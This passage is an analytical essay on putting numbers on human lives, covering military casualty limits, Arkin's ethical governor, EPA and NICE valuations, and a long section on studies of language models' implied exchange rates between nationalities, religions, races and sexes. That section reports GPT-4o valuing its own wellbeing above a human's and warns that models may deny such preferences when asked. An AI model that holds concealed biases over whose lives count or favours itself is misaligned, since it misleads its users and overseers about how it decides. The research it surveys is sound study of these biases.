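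Both accounts could be true of different officers, or of different months in the war. If the threshold only determined who decided, officers should have rejected many strikes below it, especially strikes on junior militants with an estimate close to 20. If officers considered up to 20 civilian casualties acceptable for a strike on a junior militant, they should have approved nearly all of these strikes. The military's records could show which happened, but neither side has published how many strikes officers approved and refused at each level of expected harm.

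### Machines that compute proportionality

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed giving part of this judgement to a machine. He argued that robots might obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, who can be frightened, angry or vengeful. His "ethical governor" is software that checks a robot's planned attack before the robot can fire.

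The governor first checks the attack against absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking a protected site. If the attack violates none of them and the robot's orders require it, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It searches for the combination of weapon and firing position that destroys the target with the least collateral damage. If even that option would do more collateral damage than the target's military importance justifies, the governor blocks the attack.

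Much of this is feasible in principle, because choosing the less harmful of two weapons doesn't require an exchange rate between civilians and military advantage. The last step does require one, so someone has to tell the governor how much damage each level of military importance justifies, such as up to three expected deaths for a target of medium importance. The software can apply that number consistently, but it can't derive it from the treaty. As the example of the tank shows, someone would also have to keep revising each target's importance as the battle changed.

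Dorsey objects to numerical assessment even when a human makes the final decision. She is concerned with decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence, suggest targets and estimate harm. In her view, proportionality requires moral and legal reasoning about a particular situation, and it is meant to be difficult. She thinks numbers can weaken that reasoning in several ways:

- Commanders may trust a system's recommendation too readily, or have so many targets to approve that they skip the checks.
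- An early casualty estimate may influence their judgement even after new information contradicts it.
- If they follow recommendations for long enough, they may lose the skill to make the assessment themselves.

These are plausible risks, and the 20-second checks that Abraham's source described would be an extreme case. But Dorsey's objection is stronger against a fixed limit on civilian deaths than against an estimate of them. The legal test depends on the harm an attacker expects, so a commander who refuses to estimate deaths can't apply it. An unaided commander may also misjudge the danger, and an intuition is harder to check against the outcome than a number. Gillard wants armed forces to develop methods that help commanders give weight to civilian harm. Dorsey recommends training and safeguards that keep the judgement with a person, rather than a ban on decision-support systems, and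 she accepts that these systems can sometimes protect civilians.

### The weight of a child's life

A casualty limit normally counts every civilian as one. Most legal experts read the proportionality rule the same way, since the treaty does not distinguish between civilians. Provost and Wijenayake argue that the law requires commanders to give more weight to a child's death than to an adult's when they could reasonably know that children are present.

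They argue first from other parts of the law of war, which already give children special protection, for example in evacuations and safety zones. The law also ranks civilian objects, so damaging a historic bridge counts for more than damaging an ordinary one. They add that many armed forces treat children differently in practice. An Israeli military lawyer told them of a basic rule against killing children in targeted killings, although they note that the war since October 2023 has changed what the military accepts. This is weak evidence of general practice, because they interviewed only ten current or former members of five countries' armed forces, and members of several other countries' forces were reluctant to take part.

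Giving children a higher weight could change who has to approve a strike. Suppose the limit is 20 and a strike is expected to kill ten adults and six children. If everyone counts as one, the total is 16. If each child counts as two, the total is 22, and the decision goes to a more senior officer. Provost and Wijenayake don't propose a number, so Reisner would still not know whether to count a child as two adults or five.

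Some experts fear that ranking civilians could lead to treating some lives as worth less. Provost and Wijenayake reply that extra weight for children takes nothing away from adults, because it only makes commanders reconsider more attacks. This is true when a commander is deciding whether to attack at all, but not when choosing between two ways of attacking. Suppose a strike during school hours would kill three adults at home, while a strike in the evening would kill two children. If a child counts as two adults, the commander should strike during school hours, which kills one more person. The EPA's discount for older people had a similar effect in the earlier driving example.

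Soldiers also have to recognise children from the air. In February 2010, an American drone crew was watching three pickup trucks in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Analysts in Florida reported at least one child near the vehicles, but the crew doubted them. The analysts then changed "child" to "adolescent", which one of them took to mean ages 7 to 13 and another 9 to 14. When the helicopter crews were ordered to attack, nobody mentioned possible children. The attack killed between 16 and 23 people, and the injured included children aged 5, 12 and 14. A military investigation found that everyone in the trucks was a civilian.

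## The values language models appear to place on lives

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and then from further training on how to answer. Engineers don't enter a number for the value of a life at any stage. If a model's choices favour some lives over others, researchers have to estimate the implied values from those choices.

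Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the choices of 23 models in this way. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### From paired choices to utilities

In each question, the researchers gave the model two statements, labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with one letter. The main set of 500 statements ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. To compare lives, the researchers used statements about people being saved from terminal illness, and varied the number of people and their country. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

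They then fitted a statistical model much like the one that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine voters. It gives each statement an average utility μ, which is higher the more often the language model picks that statement, and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing statement x over statement y is:

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

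The utilities fitted the larger models' choices well and predicted choices that the researchers had held back. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent value systems. An exchange rate requires some coherence, because a model that chose at random would have no rate to measure.

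### What a rate of ten to one means

The utility of saving people from a given country turned out to rise with the logarithm of their number. The researchers therefore fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and a is how steeply utility rises with the number saved. Suppose that a is 0.5 for both countries, and that b is 0.65 for Japan and −0.50 for the United States. (These values are invented to give a rate near the reported one.)

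| People saved | Utility if Japanese | Utility if American |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.95 | 1.80 |

To find the exchange rate, set the utility of saving N Americans equal to the utility of saving one Japanese person:

0.5 × ln(N) − 0.50 = 0.65

This gives ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10. The curves predict that the model would be equally likely to choose ten Americans or one Japanese person. If each variance is 0.5, it would choose one Japanese person over one American about 87% of the time. The method is better than the Moral Machine's at measuring a weight, because it varies the number of lives to find the point where the choice reverses.

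The rate depends heavily on a. If a were 0.25 for both countries, with b unchanged, the rate would be about 100 to 1. A modest preference between countries can therefore produce a very large exchange rate when a model's choices barely distinguish one life from ten.

The logarithm also makes the result awkward to use in a cost function. Going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to 100. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for gambles came close to the average utility of the possible outcomes. If that also holds for these curves, saving ten people for certain has the same utility as a coin toss between saving one and saving 100. The coin toss saves 50.5 people on average, so a machine that minimised expected deaths would choose it.

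GPT-4o's choices also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. They implied that roughly ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. In a separate comparison of years of healthy life, its choices ranked its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The researchers warn that a model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

### Wording, order and forced choice

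Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini depended on how the questions were asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

But a strong correlation doesn't guarantee a stable exchange rate, because the correlation compares a whole list of utilities, which run from about −3 to 3. In the worked example, halving the utility gap between the countries from 1.15 to 0.575 might hardly affect such a correlation, but it would cut the exchange rate from 10 to about 3.2.

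A critic who reran the study's code found a rewording that did have a large effect. The original question mentions only the people saved under each option, and the critic added that the people in the other option would die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

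The critic suggested that a model could read the original question as asking it to compare two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save. News that someone in the United States has recovered from malaria is good for the patient but also suggests that malaria may be spreading there. The study's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that terminal illness is common everywhere, so news of a recovery would have no similar implication. Adding that the people "would otherwise die" had also made little difference.

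The first author did accept that a model has no single set of utilities, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The critic's rewording left the groups in the same order, so GPT-4o's choices may well contain a real bias, but the headline figure of ten to one applies only when GPT-4o answers one version of the question without reasoning.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whatever the options were, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to pick a letter expresses indifference this way. They average the answers over both orders, so a model that always answers A is counted as choosing each option 50% of the time. Averaging also makes the resulting utilities better at predicting other choices.

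That is good evidence for averaging, but the average can't show why a model kept answering A. A model that ignored the question's content would also score 50%, which would look like impartiality in a comparison of lives. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns about this kind of fixed answer. It also found a larger effect of language than the original study did. When eight models answered 18 dilemmas in English translation, the probability of a given answer moved by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model changed between two and six of its answers.

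Later work also questions whether a single ranking describes a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, using data that include Moral Machine dilemmas. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements from the original study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

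GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, met this standard across all seven versions in only 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so a larger model isn't necessarily more coherent. The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues also excluded categories in which only a quantity could change, so they didn't test whether models consistently prefer saving more lives to saving fewer.

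### Results for newer models

In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, ran the exchange-rate experiment on about a dozen newer models. The rates between countries varied widely:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern, with Nigerian lives at the top and American and European lives well below.
- Kimi K2, a Chinese model, ranked countries in a similar order, but a Nigerian life counted for less than two American ones.
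- Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google, was nearly even. The highest-valued nationality was worth only 33% more than the lowest.
- GPT-5 was almost perfectly even, though on a different question, about people dying instead of people being saved.

The results for race and sex varied less between models. Most models gave white people's lives much less weight than those of other groups, and GPT-5 gave them about a twentieth as much. All the models favoured women over men to some degree. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to equality on both race and sex.

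The measure also made a large difference here. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked about years of healthy life instead of terminal illness, white people's lives counted for about half as much as others', a much smaller gap. When it was asked about deaths, people from the Middle East ranked below white people, although many answers were unusable. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, produced a positive utility for Chinese deaths, which seems more likely to be noise than a preference.

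arctotherium used the original kind of wording and ran the models without reasoning, which would have cost about 100 times as much. Spelling out the deaths and letting the model reason both reportedly shrank GPT-4o-era rates, so these figures probably overstate the gaps that a user of a reasoning model would meet.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that the choices can be coherent in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Fitted utilities correctly predicted 93% of held-back choices about lives in different countries and 99% of those about people of different religions. This supports the original finding that a model's answers to one kind of question follow a stable ranking, but it doesn't confirm any particular exchange rate.

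### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A ranking of hypothetical outcomes would matter much more if it also guided a model's actions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this only with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers were hypothetical too.

Zhou and Ackerman asked models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Some versions offered an outcome that ranked high in that model's own choices, such as saving people from a favoured country, and others offered one that ranked low. Other language models then judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

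Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize. The models could do better, since the work they did when urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They did worse when the prize was a harmful cause.

This is strong evidence that the preferences don't act as incentives in writing tasks. It is less informative about decisions in which a model compares people directly, because a model could write equally good essays for every cause and still put one nationality first when asked to allocate medicine. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost. They report that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but results for task performance were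 mixed.

Other experiments give mixed evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how persistently models worked on an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences between tasks. Those preferences concerned kinds of work, such as explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and not whose life to save.

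In strategic games, by contrast, models favoured their own payoff more than their answers to direct questions predicted, according to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models reported on a questionnaire with their choices in realistic dilemmas, and found a correlation of only 0.32. The correlation for 47 people was not much higher, at 0.41.

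None of these experiments measures how a model trades off lives when it acts. In a direct test, an agent would divide a rescue budget or rank patients, with only the nationality of the people affected changing between trials. Until someone runs such a test on current models, the claim that a model would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person remains an extrapolation from single-letter answers.

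### Retraining on a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's accidental preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. They simulated the assembly by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, play citizens whose profiles were drawn from US census data on age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.

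Six simulated citizens voted on each question. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the citizens had. If four of the six preferred option A, for example, the target for A was 67%. The training also limited changes to the model's internal workings so that it would keep its general abilities.

The model's agreement with the citizens' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training. Its political preferences also moved visibly away from the cluster containing most models. In open questions, the retrained model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. These results show that training can change a model's stated preferences, but they don't include its exchange rates between lives.

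The simulation leaves out most of what makes an assembly attractive, because its members vote without hearing evidence or arguing with each other. A panel of six is also very small. If the public split 60% to 40% on a question, six people drawn at random would produce a majority for the less popular side 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. Training on thousands of questions should average out some of this noise.

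The simulated assembly can't average out a bias in the model that plays the citizens. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models whose preferences the researchers had studied, so the smaller model may partly have learned the larger one's implied weights. The researchers' instructions also shaped the votes by telling the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. In effect, the values came from the researchers and Llama, while census data determined which Americans Llama imitated. Even a real American assembly would be an odd choice for deciding how much a Nigerian life counts against an American one, since no Nigerians would have a vote.

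arctotherium wants developers to make the choice openly, by deciding what relative values they intend, publishing them and testing their models against them. The blogger suspects that xAI made Grok 4 Fast's choices even-handed on purpose, but the evidence is only that the results resemble Musk's views. A developer could easily publish a target of one to one for every nationality. Testing it would also require a fixed wording and a tolerance. If the tolerance were two to one, GPT-4o would fail on American and Japanese lives under the original wording, at 6.2, and pass with the deaths spelled out, at 1.7.

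## Why policy makers avoid stating the numbers

An AI developer could publish its intended exchange rates between lives, but public officials facing similar choices have often kept their numbers vague or withdrawn them. German law leaves open whether a car may count the people at risk, the Pentagon dropped its casualty cut-off values in 2018, and in 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from certain pollutants. Officials may be right to refuse to state numbers. They may also fear public anger or blame for a particular death, need vague wording to keep their allies together, or face voters who care more about people they can see than about statistics.

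### Anger at people who weigh lives against money

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone compares a sacred value, such as life or justice, with money. A community treats a sacred value as infinitely important, so even comparing it with money looks like a betrayal. In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a manager at a major hospital.

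Some participants read that Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. The rest read that he had only one liver and could save either Johnny or an equally sick boy of six. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. He then either saved Johnny or didn't, which made eight versions in all. The table gives average outrage for each version on a scale from 1 to 7.

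| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: kept the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look better when he was choosing between two boys, but worse when he was choosing between a boy and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. An official who publishes a monetary value for a life may therefore lose support even while spending generously on safety, because publishing it shows that someone thought hard about the price.

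People across most of the political spectrum share this anger. In another experiment, conservative, liberal and Marxist students were all outraged by markets in things like votes, organs and adoption rights. The libertarian students hardly minded, but there were only 12 of them.

The hospital story probably overstates the problem for real budgets, though. Participants never learned what the equipment and the doctors would do for other patients, whereas money that a health budget spends on saving some lives usually can't be spent on saving others. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. In one of his earlier experiments, opposition to selling organs softened when people believed that sales would save lives, and that the poor would get help with buying organs and wouldn't have to sell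 their own. If Robert had explained that $1 million would save three other patients, participants might have been much less angry.

### Blame for a number on paper

In 1994, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died when the rear door of his mother's Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had analysed the door latch and decided against a new part, which would have cost $0.50 per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. A jury ordered the company to pay $250 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

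The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), suggests that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, while the company compared the cost of changing every vehicle with the small number of deaths the change might prevent. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. Even a sound cost-benefit analysis didn't make them less likely to award punitive damages. They awarded more if the company had used the higher value of life that government agencies use, apparently because they took the company's number as a starting point. A juror who wants to send a message might award $2 million against a company that valued a life at $1 million, but $10 million against one that used $7 million.

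The advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor (1999) reports that Exxon funded Viscusi's work on punitive damages in 1998, while the company was appealing against a $5 billion award for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. This funding is a reason for some caution about the result. But Robert MacCoun finds the result unsurprising in his published comment on the experiment, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He points to the outcry over the Ford Pinto, for which Ford had rejected an $11 safety alteration after comparing costs and benefits.

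General Motors discouraged its staff from writing about danger. Its list of words to avoid included "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". In 2007 the company estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost about $100 million, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company estimated how many deaths a recall would prevent. It eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch. Some of those deaths may have occurred before 2007, but preventing 11 would have justified the cost at the $9.2 million per life that the Department of Transportation was using in 2014.

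Government agencies face protesters more often than juries. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reports that some demonstrators at one protest against the EPA's discount for older people wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37%". The agency's main estimate of the benefits of its Clear Skies plan was $93 billion, and its alternative estimate, which included the discount, was $11 billion. Cutting the whole $93 billion by 37% would leave about $59 billion, so most of the difference must have come from other assumptions, which were harder to state briefly. Grist reports that Christine Todd Whitman said, "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life", when she withdrew the discount, but her agency kept using a value of a statistical life.

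Agencies also seem to be blamed more for changing a number than for how high or low it is. In 2008 environmental activists criticised the EPA for lowering its value of a statistical life, although the new figure was still more than $1 million above the Department of Transportation's, which had just gone up, according to *Cosmic Markdown*, a news report of the time. An agency that expects its estimates to change therefore has a reason not to publish the first one. Not publishing a number protects an agency only partly, however, since critics accused the EPA in 2026 of valuing lives at zero.

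### Wording that people can agree on

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies distribute goods when some people will die without them. A society first decides how much to supply, then who gets it. Every method conflicts with some value that people claim to hold absolutely. A market favours the rich, a lottery ignores need, and an official who openly ranks patients denies that all lives are equal. Some societies use bodies like juries, which can decide a case without giving reasons. A society may also switch methods over time, as people lose patience with the current one's neglect of certain values.

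Vague wording helps policy makers reach agreement, because people who disagree about a number may still accept the same phrase. Suppose half of a committee wants a car to kill one person if that saves five, and the other half thinks this is wrong. The whole committee can sign a report that calls reducing injuries "justifiable", but only half could sign a formula that decides such cases.

A committee that avoids stating the numbers may never reach a decision. *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise* (Hoffmaster and Hooker, 2013) describes an American committee that had spent almost a decade trying to revise the rules for allocating kidneys. Its members wanted to balance equality, which favours whoever has waited longest, against efficiency, which favours whoever would live longest with the kidney. Hoffmaster and Hooker blame the delay on the "amorphous notion" of balancing. They would rather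 have policy makers compromise openly, both within each policy and by leaning towards different values in successive policies.

Explicit numbers don't always break up a coalition. Fewer than 1% of the people who commented on the original lung score opposed it, although it stated every weight. A weight is easy to bargain over, since people who want 5% and people who want 15% can settle on 10%. The question of whether a car may kill one person to save five has no such midpoint, so vagueness is more useful to policy makers in that case.

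*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues for another way out, which is to let machines make some tragic choices so that people don't have to bear the moral stain. It defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations that no decision can reconcile. Handing over the choice might well comfort the person in the driver's seat, but it does less for the engineer, who still has to decide how the machine will choose.

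### Victims people can see

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, many strangers will mail in money. But if hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate without a sales tax and a few more people will die, hardly anyone will offer money (quoted by Stafforini). In another example, a town spends millions of dollars to rescue a trapped miner but won't pay $200,000 for a guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. According to Econlib, Schelling didn't think this was irrational, because abandoning a known person in distress is different from accepting a small risk on the road.

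A stated number is hard to defend because officials choose it with statistical lives in mind and then have to justify it to an identified person's family. In the late 1980s Oregon planned to move public health money from transplants to services such as care for pregnant women. Nobody could name the babies this spending would save, but the state's refusal to pay for a bone marrow transplant for a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia caused intense controversy.

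Some of the anger at Robert may have the same source, since Johnny is named and the patients who would benefit from the equipment are not. The name itself mattered little, because when Robert had to choose between Johnny and an unnamed boy, participants were about equally outraged whichever boy he saved. But both boys were particular children on a waiting list, unlike the patients who would benefit from the equipment.

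### Whether some values resist numbers

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagines having a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs all of it, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Taurek denies that he ought to save the five just because there are more of them.

Taurek argues that if the one person owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without wronging the others, and infers that a stranger may also choose to save him. He then rejects the idea that the five deaths add up to a greater loss, because each of the five would lose one life, just as the one would, and nobody would suffer all five losses. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance.

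Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that people may favour themselves because their own lives are at stake, but a stranger doesn't have that reason. He also argued that counting people doesn't require that any one person suffer the total harm. He wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," meaning that if a rescuer gives equal weight to saving each person, saving five has more weight than saving one.

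Parfit's reply is especially convincing for rules made before anyone knows who the victims will be, as in the German Ethics Commission's argument. Each of the six would then have a better chance of surviving under a rule that saves the five than under a coin toss. Even if Taurek is right, his argument applies only to harms to different people, so it gives no reason to refuse to weigh a life against parked cars.

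A broader objection is that some values can't be compared at all. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed that two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and a slight improvement to one still doesn't make it better. *Lesser-Evil Justifications* describes someone torn between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy. A slightly higher salary wouldn't settle that choice, though it would settle one between two otherwise identical law firms.

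A weighted sum can't represent this. If braking and swerving have equal sums, one more dollar of damage to the parked cars makes the machine brake.

Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare, and that someone willing to name a price for a friend is a poor friend. Tetlock and colleagues based their account of taboo trade-offs partly on this idea. The idea fits friends and parents better than a road agency, whose job includes deciding which dangerous junctions to rebuild first.

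Ruth Chang distinguishes values that have no common unit from values that people can't rank. For example, no natural unit measures both deaths and minutes of delay, but everyone can rank a death as worse than a minute's delay. *Incommensurability for Dessert and Desert* (1998) accepts her reasons and withdraws any suggestion that the two are the same. Chang also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. In such cases, she thinks, a person can create a reason by committing to one option. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* extends this idea to whole societies, which could commit through elections to a value such as solidarity with the weak.

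This is a good argument against claiming that one exact number is correct. Most people would agree that a guardrail is worth building at $1,000 per death prevented and not at $10 billion, but reason may not settle the matter for a wide range of figures in between. It is a weaker argument for saying nothing, since an agency could publish the range and explain why it chose a figure within it.

### Britain's threshold and America's ban

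Britain publishes a range of this kind for medicines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to pay for, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. A medicine that adds two years of life at a quality of 0.7 adds 1.4 QALYs. If it costs £42,000 more than the existing treatment, the extra cost is £30,000 per QALY.

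NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for about two decades. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that committees could recommend a medicine below the range, generally rejected one above it, and considered other factors in between, such as uncertainty and innovation. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000. pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* calls this a 25% increase, but only the lower limit rose by that much; the upper limit rose by 17%. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year as a result. Its notice on the change explains that treatments for ultra-rare diseases have separate thresholds of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, so even an open system can have several prices for the same gain in health.

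Ministers decided to raise the standard threshold. Since 24 March 2026, new regulations have let them set it, and NICE need not consult anyone on the resulting changes to its procedures (UK government, 2026). *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, a critical commentary by occamresearch, says the change came from a trade negotiation and not from a review of the evidence. Britain and the United States had agreed a deal that spared British medicines from new American tariffs. NICE says the thresholds aim to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, and that an elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service.

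Patients elsewhere in the health service may lose out because of the higher threshold. Suppose the NHS could gain a QALY for £15,000 by hiring nurses. If it instead spent £35,000 to gain one QALY from a new medicine, other patients would lose 2.3 QALYs. Because the threshold is public, critics can make this calculation and ask ministers to defend the result.

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federally funded research institute from using dollars per QALY as a threshold for recommending care. It also bars Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide what it covers or how much it pays.

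Policy makers avoid stating the numbers mainly because valuing treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can give disabled people's lives less value. Suppose a drug gives ten extra years to someone in full health and ten to a wheelchair user with a quality-of-life rating of 0.7. The first person gains 10 QALYs and the second gains 7. At £30,000 per QALY, the drug would be worth up to £300,000 for the first person and £210,000 for the second.

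Raising the wheelchair user's rating to 1 would remove the difference, but a treatment that restored the ability to walk would then count as having no benefit. One compromise is to count every extra year of life in full and use the quality ratings only when a treatment improves someone's health.

The disability objection is a good reason for lawmakers to reject this measure, but not to reject every measure, since Medicare still has to decide what to cover. The American government is also inconsistent, because the Department of Transportation bases its injury values on estimates of lost healthy life, which is much the same idea.

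### What silence costs

An agency that refuses to put a value on life can end up using a lower one. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. It regarded lives as too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical bills from each death. The rule's costs then exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. A new analysis used a value of a statistical life of $3 million, about ten times the amount previously counted for each death. The benefits now exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

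If each agency avoids stating a number, the numbers implied by their decisions can also differ widely. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine.

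Tammy Tengs and John Graham then studied 185 of these measures more closely. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year.

Individual estimates can be unreliable. A summary of the work, published by the think tank NCPA, puts the cost of seat belts on school buses at about $2.8 million per year of life saved. It also lists them as costing $1.6 million a year and saving one child's life a year. If that child would have lived another 70 years, the cost is about $23,000 per year of life, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

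The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling dispute what such studies prove. They point out that many of the expensive environmental measures had never taken effect, so cancelling them would free no money. Even when a rule costs a company millions of dollars, repealing it wouldn't send that money to a vaccination programme. The studies also counted deaths but left out many other harms that pollution controls prevent, such as nonfatal illness and damage to wildlife.

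They also object to discounting future lives. Many toxins cause cancer decades after exposure. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a year of life saved 30 years from now counts as 0.23 of a year today, which makes a measure that prevents exposure look more than four times as expensive per year of life saved.

These objections seriously weaken the claim about 60,000 lives, but they do less damage to the case for stating values. If officials turned down the most expensive measures, it may have been because somebody had calculated the cost. Discounting is also easier to challenge when an analyst has to publish the rate.

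### Which explanation fits which case

Fear of blame best explains why carmakers avoid stating the numbers. A company chooses its weights for a whole fleet, but a jury would consider them in a case about one victim. The military had a different incentive, because a number may protect the people who follow it even if it exposes whoever set it to blame. According to Peter Gersten, American officers adopted casualty limits to stop lawyers from second-guessing commanders.

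Germany has not said whether autonomous systems should count people, mainly because its Ethics Commission could not reach a consensus. Principle is also a reason, since the ban on offsetting lives resembles Taurek's refusal to add them up. Neither reason explains why the law sets no threshold below which a risk to life is small enough to accept to avoid property damage. The taboo on putting a price on life may explain that better.

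The claim that some values can't be compared applies best to the military rule of proportionality, which weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, because the two have no common unit. But commanders can still tell which outweighs the other in easy cases, so the claim supports leaving hard cases to judgement more than it supports refusing to estimate deaths.

None of the five explanations fits the EPA well. Its spokesperson used the language of sacred values, but the agency had put a dollar value on lives for decades. A taboo on doing so also doesn't explain why its mercury analysis left out the number of deaths. A simpler possibility is that including the missing benefits would have made some of its decisions harder to defend.

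The lung score mostly weighs patients against each other. In the original version, only 5 of the 100 points were for the cost of travel. The score is therefore closer to Robert's choice between two boys, where people thought better of him for deliberating longer.

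## Who should set the weights and who answers for them

When a law or an agency leaves a number unstated, somebody else has to choose it. In *How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death and Everything In-Between*, Frischmann imagines propane tanks falling off a truck towards a driverless car and lists seven rules the car could follow. One favours whoever has paid the most for special insurance, and another follows the owner's answers to a morality test. Frischmann argues that data and algorithms can't choose among such rules, so a person must.

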